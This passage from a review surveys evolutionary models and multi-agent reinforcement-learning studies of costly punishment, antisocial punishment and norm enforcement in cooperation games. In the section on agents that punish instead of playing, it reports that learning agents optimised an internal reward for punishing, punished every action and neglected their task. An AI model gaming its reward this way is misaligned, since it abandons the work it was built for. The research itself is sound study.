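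If the only strategies are free riding, contributing, and contributing while punishing free riders, a third of the population are punishers. A free rider meets 1.33 punishers on average and loses 1.33. A contributor loses 0.4 by contributing and, averaged over punishers and non-punishers, another 0.2 by punishing. Contributors therefore lose about 0.7 less than free riders.

With all eight strategies, half of the agents punish free riders and half punish contributors. Whether or not they contribute, agents meet an average of two others who punish them, and lose 2 as a result. Contributors and free riders also spend the same amount on punishing, on average. Contributors therefore earn 0.4 less than free riders, the same gap as when nobody can punish.

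The simulations produced the same result when exploration was less extreme. Both free riders and contributors included agents that punished each type, but cooperation never did better than chance. When agents explored often, selection worked against punishers of every kind. Excluding loners from punishment no longer helped and instead made matters worse, because loners escaped the losses that contributors and free riders inflicted on each other. García and Traulsen's more hopeful result therefore depends on rare exploration.

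The two kinds of punishment cancel out because the model generates both equally often. Hauser and colleagues warn against leaving out strategies merely because they seem unlikely, and they are right that the earlier results depended on omitting them. But giving every strategy the same chance is also an assumption, and it would not fit Boston or Nottingham, where antisocial punishment was rare. If agents explore by drawing on habits like those in these cities, the two kinds of punishment will not fully cancel out, and punishment may still favour contributors.

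The size of each random change in behaviour could matter too. In these models, a single change can turn a contributor who never punishes into a free rider who punishes all contributors. *Strict or Graduated Punishment* points out that results may differ if each change only slightly adjusts how much an agent punishes. The outcome might then depend on where the population started.

### When agents know who punishes

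In the models so far, agents know nothing about each other before deciding whether to contribute. In *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite* (2012), Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen let players know each other's reputation for punishing, which makes it profitable to punish free riders and no one else.

The worked example can show why. Suppose strangers form new groups every round, and each group contains one opportunist, who contributes only if another member is known to punish free riders. In a group without a known punisher, the three contributors earn 24 tokens each. In a group with one, the opportunist also contributes and everyone earns 32. The punisher doesn't have to spend anything, because there is no free rider to punish.

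The second-order free riders in her group also earn 32, but only when they meet someone like her. She takes her reputation into every group and so always earns 32. Imitation will therefore favour her. A player known for punishing contributors gives opportunists another reason to keep their tokens, so he loses the 8 he would have gained from their contributions.

A known punisher's advantage over second-order free riders shrinks as punishers become common, because most groups then contain one anyway. The advantage also depends on opportunists contributing in response to her reputation. Some participants in Nikiforakis's experiment retaliated when they learned who had punished them, which would make a known punisher a target. A player can earn the reputation only by punishing someone where others can see it, so at least some punishment has to take place, and it lowers the punisher's payoff.

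A simulation described in EvoLudo's online tutorial *Reward & Punishment* shows the same effect on a grid. Its agents may free ride when they know they can get away with it, which allows punishers to break up clusters of contributors who don't punish. In the end everyone contributes and punishment is no longer needed, although the readiness to punish still keeps free riders out.

Agents may not need to know each individual's reputation if they can see what enforcement exists. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, again allowed every possible strategy. Coordinated punishment of free riders could emerge from individual decisions, but so could coordinated punishment of contributors, which undermined cooperation when agents could not adjust their behaviour to the enforcement around them. Salahshour (2021),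 in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, reports that punishment can evolve without reputation or fixed neighbours if it is funded from a shared pool. Because that model changes how punishment is funded, it does not overturn Rand and Nowak's results for individual peer punishment.

### How free riders can undercut antisocial punishers

Antisocial punishment has its own weakness, because punishers must give up some of their own payoff to do it. Szolnoki and Perc studied four strategies: plain contributors, plain free riders, contributors who punish free riders, and free riders who punish contributors (the antisocial punishers). Both kinds of punisher gave up the same amount to punish and did the same damage.

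When any agent could meet any other, contributors died out unless the multiplier exceeded the group size, in which case there is no dilemma. Szolnoki and Perc then placed the agents on the same kind of grid as in Perc's model of pool punishment, again in groups of five. With a multiplier of 3.8, contributors survived even without punishment by forming clusters, and antisocial punishers rarely survived. With a multiplier of 3, clustering alone was not enough to sustain contributors. If the grid held only punishing contributors and antisocial punishers, the contributors always lost, no matter how much punishment reduced the punisher's payoff or the target's.

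Adding plain free riders reversed the result. In one simulation on a grid of 640,000 agents, an agent lost 0.8 if all four others in its group punished it, and an agent that punished all four others lost 0.36. The simulation began with the four strategies scattered at random, and most of the contributors soon disappeared. A few punishing contributors survived as a small cluster in an area of plain free riders.

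The plain free riders around this cluster lose to it because the contributors punish them and they don't punish back. The antisocial punishers are further out, and would beat the contributors if they reached them. But the plain free riders are between the two groups, and they beat the antisocial punishers wherever both are close to contributors.

In a group of two punishing contributors, two plain free riders and one antisocial punisher, each member receives 1.2 from the project. The contributors' punishment takes 0.4 from each of the other three, leaving a plain free rider with 0.8. The antisocial punisher loses another 0.18 by punishing the two contributors, which leaves it with 0.62. Its neighbours therefore tend to copy the plain free riders, who are second-order free riders on the antisocial side because they share any benefits of antisocial punishment without punishing anyone themselves.

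As a result, a thin layer of plain free riders forms around the cluster and moves outwards. The free riders replace the antisocial punishers outside the layer, while punishing contributors replace the free riders on its inner edge. Once the last antisocial punisher has gone, the contributors take over the rest of the layer, and everyone contributes. To test this directly, Szolnoki and Perc placed two clusters of punishing contributors among antisocial punishers. The small one, which had a layer of plain free riders around it, grew until it filled the grid. The larger one had no such layer and shrank.

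The mechanism depends on how much payoff punishers give up to punish. If they give up very little, plain free riders gain little by leaving punishment to others, and they displace the antisocial punishers too slowly. The three remaining strategies may then replace one another in an endless cycle, or the antisocial punishers may win. Within limits, making punishers give up more helps the contributors, even though they have to give up more as well. If punishers lose too much relative to the damage they do, free riders take over.

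Szolnoki and Perc think that Rand, Armao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because their grid was too small. On a small grid, the last punishing contributors can die out by chance before any cluster starts to grow. Even among 640,000 agents, punishing contributors only just survived, and some of the other simulations used up to 36 million agents. The mechanism also worked under Rand, Armao and colleagues' rule for replacing agents, though more slowly.

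This criticism is fair for a theory of very large populations. But a group of a few hundred agents is much more like the small grid, where a chance event in the first few rounds can decide the outcome.

The agents on Szolnoki and Perc's grid also only copy their neighbours and never pick a strategy at random. Occasional exploration might help cooperation by letting lost clusters form again. Frequent exploration could harm it, because new antisocial punishers would keep appearing inside the clusters, behind the layer that would otherwise keep them out.

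## Reinforcement-learning agents that are rewarded for punishing

Agents in the evolutionary models copy complete rules from one another, but a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn by trial and error how to move, recognise an offender and hit one before it can learn whether punishing is worthwhile. Two studies led by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examined how groups of agents learn these skills. Both rewarded agents for punishing the right target, so they provide evidence about how agents learn whom to punish, but not about whether agents would punish if it left them worse off.

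### The poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, built a two-dimensional world in which eight agents eat berries. The berries come in 24 colours, are worth 4 points each, and grow back fast enough that agents don't have to compete for them. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes 100 time steps to act. After that, every berry the agent eats is worth 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is very hard to trace the loss to the poisonous one. Without a rule to help them, the agents never learned to avoid the poison.

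In other populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, although it could not see this mark itself. Any agent could fire a punishing beam at another, with these effects on their points:

| Target | Change for the punisher | Change for the target | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

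A punisher always loses 20 points for hitting another agent with the beam, but if the target is marked, the punisher also gains the 35 points that the target loses. A correct punishment therefore earns a net 15 points, almost as much as four berries, while a mistaken one loses as much as five berries earn. Ignoring the time it takes, punishing gains points on average if more than four in seven targets are marked. Eating a taboo berry earns 4 points but risks losing 35, so even without the poison it is not worth eating once others punish more than about 11 per cent of violations.

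These payoffs remove the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing a marked target earns an agent 15 points ($K = -15$ in the volunteer's dilemma), so an agent that leaves the punishing to others gives up those points. The first hit also removes the mark, so only one agent can collect the reward for each offence.

The payoffs also discourage antisocial punishment and revenge. An agent loses 20 points if it punishes someone who has kept the rule. Punishing an offender does not mark the punisher as an offender, so an agent that retaliates also loses 20 points. Agents can still punish the wrong target by mistake, but they have no lasting reason to do it deliberately. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would evolve without it.

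### How a pointless rule helped

A third set of populations had a second taboo, against a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule". For part of the training, groups with the silly rule earned more than groups with only the useful one, even though each punishment for breaking the silly rule took 20 points from the group and prevented no poisoning.

The silly rule improved enforcement of the useful one because it gave agents more practice at punishing. Agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that ate fewer taboo berries. An agent can't learn that a berry leads to punishment until others punish reliably. With two taboo berries, there were more marked agents to practise on early in training, and chasing an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate.

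Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and compared their total points, including points lost through punishment, in ten successive periods. The populations with the silly rule scored significantly higher in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but their lead did not last beyond the middle of training. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Later in training, the populations with the silly rule ate fewer taboo berries in total than those with one taboo, even though their rules forbade twice as many colours.

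Among the populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance. Köster and colleagues also placed trained agents alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more. This test supports the practice explanation because it measures what each agent had learned without interference from the others.

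An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found another benefit. Some populations with one taboo learned to punish accurately and later relapsed into hitting unmarked agents indiscriminately, but none with two taboos relapsed. Learning agents can therefore return to punishing the innocent even when they lose 20 points for each mistake.

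The silly rule tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or the poison took longer to act, since both made it harder for agents to discover the danger on their own. Among groups of six to ten agents, it helped most with eight, the number in the main experiment, so other group sizes would have given a less striking result.

### Learning the rule from other agents' punishments

In the berry world, the program sets which berries are taboo and marks every offender correctly. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021, final version 2023), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues instead had agents work out the rule from one another's punishments. Agents punish by zapping each other with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second follows soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.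 Zapping uses up a move, but Vinitsky and colleagues list no loss of points for the punisher.

Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. It trains on every occasion when any agent in the group could have zapped another. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. The agent then receives an internal reward, added to its points from the game, which depends on the classifier's estimate $\Psi$ of the probability of a zap:

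$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, the penalty $\beta$ for a zap that went against the group was twice the reward $\alpha$ for a correct one. The agent also receives the classifier's prediction as an input to its decision, so it can learn which zaps will bring the reward. An agent that ignores an offender gets no penalty but misses out on $\alpha$.

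The classifier can turn a small accidental difference in how often behaviours are punished into a rule. Its training gives punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, even when unpunished cases are far more common, so it learns to label as an offence whatever the group zaps more often than average. Suppose agents firing almost at random zap idle agents on 3 per cent of occasions and working agents on 1 per cent. The classifier will tend to label idleness as an offence. Agents then earn a reward for zapping idle agents and lose points for zapping working ones, so the difference grows. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this a "runaway bandwagon effect".

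Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in a game with 16 agents and berries of three colours. Agents can replant berries in a different colour, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. A field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix, but every agent would rather eat than plant. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Agents take on the colour they last planted and can turn grey when they eat, which makes free riders visible.

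Across 20 runs, agents with the classifier concentrated more on a single colour and earned more than agents without it. They also did better in ten runs of a second game, in which apples grow only if agents clean up the same type of pollution. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the second game, so the improvement came from better-aimed punishment.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. In an all-blue field each berry is worth 1 point, compared with an average of 1.5 in an all-red or all-green one. This illustrates Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can keep almost any behaviour in place. Agents that reward themselves for agreeing with the group have no separate way to check whether the group's rule is good.

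The agents' colours could also be misleading. In an early version of the berry game, agents in a nearly uniform field had few berries left to replant, so they risked turning grey and looking like free riders. They learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid this. Vinitsky and colleagues changed the game so that agents turned grey less often once one colour dominated.

The method also required them to stop training the classifier partway through. When they let training continue in the pollution game, earnings rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why, but they suggest two explanations, both of which apply once most agents cooperate. The remaining exploratory zaps then land mainly on cooperators, so the classifier may learn to recommend punishing them. Or the classifier may lose its ability to recognise free riders because its training data no longer includes any. If the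 first explanation is right, following the group's example can itself produce antisocial punishment. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also keeps agents from updating what they count as an offence when circumstances change.

### What later agents learn from watching

The classifier depends on agents learning from punishments that others receive. When Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn only from the punishments they observed directly, the benefit was smaller. The title of a study of human participants, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, suggests that people can also learn by observing others.

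Recent language models are much less reliable at learning hidden rules. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a model as a newcomer in a simulated community with an arbitrary rule it wasn't told, such as a ban on using a particular exit. A red cross appeared on anyone who broke the rule, and the model had 200 steps to work it out before being tested in new situations. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model tested completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations but learned little from other agents' violations.

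These models had 200 steps, while Vinitsky and colleagues trained their agents for hundreds of millions, so the results are not directly comparable. The newcomer in the test also only has to follow the rule, and the red crosses appear automatically, without anyone giving anything up. But if an agent can't infer a rule from what happens to others, rewarding it for enforcing that rule will not help it choose the right targets.

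Agents can also reason explicitly about which rules would explain the behaviour they see. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, report that this requires orders of magnitude less experience than methods based mainly on trial and error. Their experiments have no sanctions. They distinguish learning a rule from being motivated to uphold it, and leave the question of motivation open.

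### What the reward could stand for

Whether the two DeepMind studies apply outside the simulation depends on who or what would supply the reward for punishing. Köster and colleagues compare their berry world to medieval Iceland, where a public "law speaker" and citizen juries identified offenders, but there were no public enforcers. Citizens could take an outlaw's property without being punished. Similarly, the 35 points that pass from a marked agent to its punisher are a kind of bounty taken from the offender.

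A bounty of this kind needs no enforcement fund, but it does need someone trustworthy to decide who has offended. In the berry world, the program decides this without error and without taking points from the agents, so only the enforcement is decentralised. If the agents made these decisions themselves, they would have a reason to accuse innocent agents, because each conviction would earn the punisher 15 points.

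The reward could also represent an emotion or a concern for reputation. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), which compares simulated agents with people, attributes a 16-percentage-point difference in punishment to reputation. Much of the punishment continued in private, which the study attributes to an inner motive to enforce fairness. But both DeepMind studies gave every agent the same incentive, whereas many of Claessens and colleagues' participants never paid to punish anyone.

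The reward for punishing could also come from a metanorm, as Köster and colleagues suggest. They expect that their agents would learn to punish non-punishers if the program marked non-punishers too. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) make sanctioning automatic, and justify this by assuming a metanorm. Their agents must reward or punish as the group's rule requires, unless they have nothing to give. But someone would have to enforce that metanorm, so the regress from Axelrod's game returns.

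A designer can program AI agents to receive a reward for punishing. This works if one organisation controls all the agents and wants the rule enforced. Vinitsky and colleagues also consider self-driving cars from competing companies, which might honk at one another to show disapproval. A company could become a second-order free rider by leaving out the internal reward, so that its cars spent no effort on enforcement while other companies' cars kept the roads orderly. Neither study tested a group in which only some agents had the reward, so neither shows whether the arrangement would survive in such a group.

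### When agents punish instead of playing

An agent may also neglect its task to pursue the reward for punishing. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a five-by-five grid. Each agent has its own colour of coin. An agent earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if it takes one of its partner's coins, the partner loses 2 points. The agents do best if each collects only its own colour.

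Agents using the classifier method came to punish every action. They optimised only the internal reward, never learned to collect coins and ended with very low earnings. Punishing everything would have been a poor strategy in the berry world, where the program defines an offence and an agent loses 20 points for hitting an innocent one. The classifier method instead defines offences by past punishments. Once two agents punish everything, the classifier can learn to predict punishment for every action, so every punishment earns $\alpha$ and none incurs the penalty $\beta$.

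The source of the reward matters too. In the berry world, the punisher's bounty comes from the offender, and the group loses 20 points each time. If two agents took turns eating a taboo berry and punishing each other, each would gain 19 points and lose 35 per cycle. The internal reward in the classifier method isn't taken from another agent, so two agents can keep collecting it without producing anything. A small group probably makes this easier, because no third agent's behaviour can contradict the pattern.

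The Coin Game result comes from five training runs in one small game, and Tang and colleagues, who reported it, were proposing a rival method. They credit the classifier method to Yaman and colleagues, whose agents sanction automatically and have no classifier, so the version Tang's group tested may differ from the original. In their three other games, agents using the classifier method did not learn to cooperate, but Tang and colleagues do not report that these agents punished everything.

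A second method that rewards punishment had a similar problem in those three games. Its agents neglected the task and earned less than ordinary learning agents without that reward. The failure in the Coin Game was therefore probably not just a fault in one implementation. Tang and colleagues call the assumption that punishing directly benefits the punisher "clearly unrealistic", and in their own method agents lose points whenever they punish.

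## Reinforcement-learning agents that must pay to punish

The two DeepMind studies rewarded their agents for punishing, so no agent had a reason to leave punishment to others. When punishing lowers an agent's own reward, as it does for people in laboratory experiments, reinforcement-learning agents have mostly failed to learn it. Cooperation has lasted where researchers kept rewarding punishment, pressured agents to copy one another, or did not let the agents decide whether to punish.

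### Seven points or twelve

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, trained groups of five agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Each agent had one partner per episode, drawn at random in some versions and chosen by the agent in others (partner selection). In each round, the partners cooperated or defected, and then came a punishment stage in which agents could punish cooperators, defectors or nobody.

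Under direct punishment, each partner decided whether to punish the other. Under third-party punishment, two randomly drawn agents from outside the pair decided, one for each partner. A third arrangement allowed both. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested each arrangement with and without partner selection, and ran each of the six versions 20 times.

Punishing always took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target had just defected, the program also gave the punisher a reward. The study compared two reward sizes.

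| Who is punished | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| A defector, with a reward of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| A defector, with a reward of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

All six versions learned to cooperate when the reward was 12, but when it was 7, the agents in all six stopped punishing and ended up defecting.

Dasgupta and Musolesi had hoped that reputation would make up for the missing points. Every agent had a public score, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In the versions with partner selection, an agent with a good score could attract more partners and so play more games. This did not make punishing worthwhile, and they conclude that reputation and partner selection do not solve the second-order problem for agents of this kind.

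The way the agents learn made the problem harder than it had to be. Each agent has up to three deep Q-networks, small neural networks that estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. One network chooses partners, one plays the game and one decides whether to punish. After an action $a$ in situation $s$ brings reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the estimate $Q$ changes as follows:

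$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $\gamma$ again discounts future points. The value of $\gamma$ was 0.9, far above the 0.38 that made punishing worthwhile in the worked example, so impatience can't explain the failure.

However, the network that plays the game receives no information about punishment. Under direct punishment, its only input is what the two partners did in the previous round, so an agent that has just lost 3 points can't respond to the loss in its next move. Its behaviour changes only as training adjusts the network over many games, and by then its other partners share the benefit. These punishers therefore had little prospect of recovering their 3 points, unlike the contributor in the worked example, who could expect to earn her five tokens back from a reformed free rider.

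Agents under direct punishment also did not see their partner's score when they played, so a reputation for punishing could not deter a partner as it does in some evolutionary models. The failure is strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against reputation in general.

### How agents learned to punish the right target

With the reward set at 12, an agent gains 2 points by punishing a defector and loses 10 by punishing a cooperator. An agent that can't yet tell them apart gains on average from punishing only when more than five in six targets are defectors. Early in training, when agents act mostly at random, about half of targets are defectors.

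Early on, groups with direct punishment punished more than any other groups, and until about episode 185 a smaller share of their punishment fell on defectors. Cooperating gave agents little protection from punishment, and defection remained common. From about episode 140, agents started to punish defectors more often, and by about episode 265 those that punished had learned to spare cooperators. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. Punishment then became rare, because few defectors remained and agents had learned not to punish cooperators. With partner selection, roughly one agent in ten kept defecting.

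Dasgupta and Musolesi call any punishment of a defector "just", even by another defector. Between episodes 140 and 350, when defection was still common, much of the just punishment must have been defectors punishing other defectors. This would count as antisocial under Herrmann and colleagues' definition, since the target had contributed as much as the punisher. If two defectors punish each other, both end up a point worse off, but each gains 2 points by punishing, whether or not the other does. The reward therefore led agents to enforce a rule they were breaking themselves, and this enforcement seems to have helped cooperation start.

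Until about episode 210, groups with third-party punishment directed a larger share of their punishment at defectors than groups with direct punishment did. They also learned to cooperate sooner, but they never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread before all the agents had met enough defectors to learn whom to punish. By contrast, the pointless rule in Köster and colleagues' berry world helped because it gave agents more offenders to practise punishing.

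It is unclear why the two arrangements started so differently. In both, the punishing network received only the last moves of the two agents in the game as input, so third parties had no better evidence about who had defected.

### More cooperation, less reward

At the end of training, groups with third-party punishment cooperated more than groups with direct punishment but earned less in total. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and earned the least.

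This is possible because punishing one cooperator takes 13 points from the group, as many as punishing 13 defectors. If agents judge 100 cooperators and punish five of them, the group loses 65 points although nobody has broken a rule. If a second agent also judges each cooperator and errs as often, the group loses 130.

Under direct punishment, agents had learned to avoid this mistake. They kept nearly all the gains from cooperation, but the remaining defectors received little punishment and so had less reason to start cooperating. Under third-party punishment, agents continued to punish, which kept giving defectors a reason to cooperate but also wasted points on punishing cooperators. By the worked example's definition, the additional punishment was overpunishment, because the groups that relied on it ended up with fewer points.

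The comparison is not entirely fair, because agents under third-party punishment also saw reputations when they decided whether to cooperate. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave agents in each arrangement the information that had produced the most cooperation in preliminary tests. Without the reputations, third-party groups with partner selection settled at a lower level of cooperation, so better information may explain part of their lead. The reported accuracy of direct punishment presumably leaves out the punishing networks' random choices. At the end of training, these networks still chose at random a fifth of the time, which alone would make an agent punish about a tenth of the cooperators it judged.

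Partner selection made a smaller difference than the type of punishment. All groups that could choose partners learned to pick cooperators almost every time. They did not generally favour agents that punished, but under direct punishment they came to favour those that punished defectors. In those groups, partner selection raised cooperation slightly and smoothed out small cycles in which free riding grew until punishment reduced it. Under third-party punishment, partner selection slowed learning a little. Groups of up to 30 agents behaved much like groups of five.

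When Dasgupta and Musolesi showed reputations to the punishing network, defection spread under both kinds of punishment. People at Brown University had done better with a public record of past behaviour, but they used it partly to work out who had punished them. The agents had no information about who had punished them in any of the six versions, so they could not take revenge or start a feud.

### Why plain contributors earn more than punishers

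In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) work out the payoffs that make punishing so hard to learn. Ten agents each choose to contribute, free ride, stay out, or contribute and punish free riders. If $p_C$, $p_D$, $p_N$ and $p_P$ are the shares of agents making these choices, each participant receives

$$G = \frac{3(p_C + p_P)}{1 - p_N}$$

from the public good, and the payoffs are

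- $G - 1$ for a contributor,
- $G - 2p_P$ for a free rider,
- $G - 1 - 0.35\,p_D$ for a punisher,
- 1 for an agent that stays out.

Suppose there are six punishers, two contributors who don't punish, and two free riders. The free riders earn 1.20, the punishers 1.33 and the other contributors 1.40, so an agent does best by contributing and leaving the punishment to others. If two punishers switch to doing this, the free riders' payoff rises to 1.60, more than anyone else's.

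A punisher earns $0.35\,p_D$ less than a contributor, so the two earn the same only when nobody free rides. Dong and colleagues calculated how learning would change every possible mixture of the four choices and found that no starting point led to lasting cooperation. However, the payoffs cover a single round, so they leave out anything a punisher might gain later if a punished free rider starts contributing.

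A metanorm helped in this model. When punishers also fined agents that contributed but did not punish, some starting mixtures led to stable cooperation, and one of three simulated groups reached it.

Dong and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Contributors and punishers act the same way towards the public good, so the program adds pressure for them to act the same way towards free riders. The less common of the two types converts to the other with a probability of 20 per cent. Where punishers are the majority, this pressure can outweigh the gap of $0.35\,p_D$. Stable cooperation then becomes possible from more starting mixtures than with the metanorm.

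But homophily also turns punishers into contributors who don't punish wherever such contributors are the majority. It can therefore preserve punishment that most contributors already practise, but it can't establish it. Even when Dong and colleagues increased the pressure, only about 40 per cent of the possible mixtures led to cooperation.

They also tested the idea with deep reinforcement learning in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow in an orchard only if some agents leave it to clear waste elsewhere. An agent could raise or lower another's reward by giving up a tenth of that amount from its own. An extra training term pushed each agent to reward and punish like others that had recently harvested and cleaned about as much as it had.

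In a group of five, some agents first learned to reward the cleaners while others took the apples and gave the cleaners nothing. Cooperation rose and fell until about 3.3 million steps into training and settled after 3.9 million. Without the additional term, groups of five and ten earned less than they did with any of Dong and colleagues' comparison methods.

Once cooperation had stabilized, two agents cleaned while the other three ate apples and rewarded the cleaners. The experiment therefore shows that pressure to conform can stop agents from free riding on the rewards that others give. It provides much less evidence about punishment, which the agents hardly needed by the end.

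### A formula that punishes on the agent's behalf

Tang and colleagues, who reported the Coin Game result, avoid the second-order problem by not letting agents decide whether to punish. In their method, each agent first trains a network to identify which actions by another agent would hurt it most. Once the network is frozen, the agent treats those actions as defections. No program has to mark the offenders, but each agent defines an offence by the harm to itself.

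A formula then determines the punishment. It divides the game into periods and counts those in which punishment failed, meaning that the target defected often and no less than before. The probability of punishing the next defection is

$$p = 1 - \frac{\text{periods in which punishment failed}}{\text{periods counted}}$$

The severity of the punishment depends on how harmful the action was. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, an agent that gave nothing received the full fine, an agent that made one of two partial contributions received 79 or 70 per cent of it, and an agent that contributed fully received none. The punisher's loss shrinks in the same proportion.

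To see when agents will learn to contribute, let $n$ players each have an endowment $e$, which they contribute or keep, and let $r$ be the multiplier. Write $A$ for what a player receives from the others' contributions, $b$ for what it expects to spend on punishing them, and $\delta$ for the fine it receives from each punisher. If every other player punishes free riding, the two expected payoffs are

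$$\text{contribute: } A + \frac{er}{n} - e - b \qquad\qquad \text{keep: } A - (n-1)\delta - b$$

The learning rule makes contributing more likely whenever it brings more than keeping, that is, when

$$\frac{er}{n} - e + (n-1)\delta > 0$$

With five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, a player gains 0.4 by free riding, as in the evolutionary models. Four fines outweigh that gain if each is above 0.1.

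The cost of punishing cancels out of the condition because it appears in both payoffs. A player punishes just as much whether or not it contributes, and it cannot choose to stop. If punishing were a choice, each player would compare $b$ with zero, and the four fines might not all be imposed. With only one willing punisher, the fine would have to exceed 0.4.

In the simulations, the cost of punishing did matter. With a fine of 0.3 or more, agents always learned to cooperate. With a fine of 0.2, they learned to cooperate when punishing cost at most 0.4, but not when it cost 0.5 to 1.4. Tang and colleagues explain that a high cost interferes with learning when the fine is small. At a fine of 0.2, an agent earns 0.4 more by contributing than by keeping. At a cost of 1.4, the same agent can lose between 0 and 5.6 in a round by punishing, depending on how many others free ride, and this variation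 can easily hide the 0.4 difference.

The formula also makes punishment less likely the longer an agent free rides. An agent that never reforms is certain to be punished in each of the first three periods, but the chance falls to one in two in the fourth and one in eight by the tenth. Tang and colleagues used a fine of 0.7 in their main public goods experiment. Four such fines, each with a one in eight chance, come to 0.35 on average, less than the 0.4 gained by free riding. Agents that learn only from recent rewards may never discover this, but one that planned far enough ahead could keep free riding until punishment became less likely.

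### Which part of the method does the work

Tang and colleagues compared their method with seven others in four games: the Coin Game, a snow-clearing game, a hunting game and a larger berry world. Ordinary reinforcement learners with a punishing action never learned to use it effectively. They kept taking each other's coins, waited for others to clear the snow, and hunted hares alone when a shared stag would have earned them more. The closest competitor, a method in which agents take on part of one another's rewards, did well in the coin and snow games but fell below the ordinary learners in the berry world.

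The failure of one comparison method, RL Punish, is puzzling. This method gives each agent a separate network for punishing and trains it on the reward of the whole group. The agents therefore have no selfish reason to free ride or to leave punishing to others, yet they did not learn to cooperate. Either useful punishment is hard to discover even without a conflict of interest, or RL Punish was poorly tuned.

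Tang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, a test called an ablation, to find out which parts mattered. The table gives the group's total reward from each game.

| | Coin Game | Snow | Hunting | Berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Punishes every defection, with no adaptive probability | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |
| Untrained network identifies defections | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |

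Removing the adaptive probability, the feature that gives the method its name, changed the totals by less than 0.2 per cent. When all agents use the method, they soon stop defecting, so it hardly matters whether they would punish defection always or only usually. The feature mattered more against programs that always defected, because it stopped agents from punishing them in vain.

These totals also leave out the points lost through punishment, so they could not show directly whether adaptive punishment saved any points. The ablation does establish that agents must identify the right offences. With an untrained network, they punished more or less arbitrary actions, and the group earned almost nothing in two of the games.

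### When only cooperators have to punish

The cost of punishing can still matter when agents do not choose whether to punish. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 reinforcement learners on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. The agents learned only whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, the program gave each cooperator a 20 per cent chance of having to punish all its defecting neighbours.

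Cooperators must punish, but they can avoid the cost by defecting. Without punishment, 47 per cent of agents cooperated. When each punishment cost 0.4, fines of up to 0.62 almost eliminated cooperation, while fines of 0.63 or more led to high cooperation. Weak punishment at that cost was therefore much worse for cooperation than none, because it led agents that might have been second-order free riders to defect instead.

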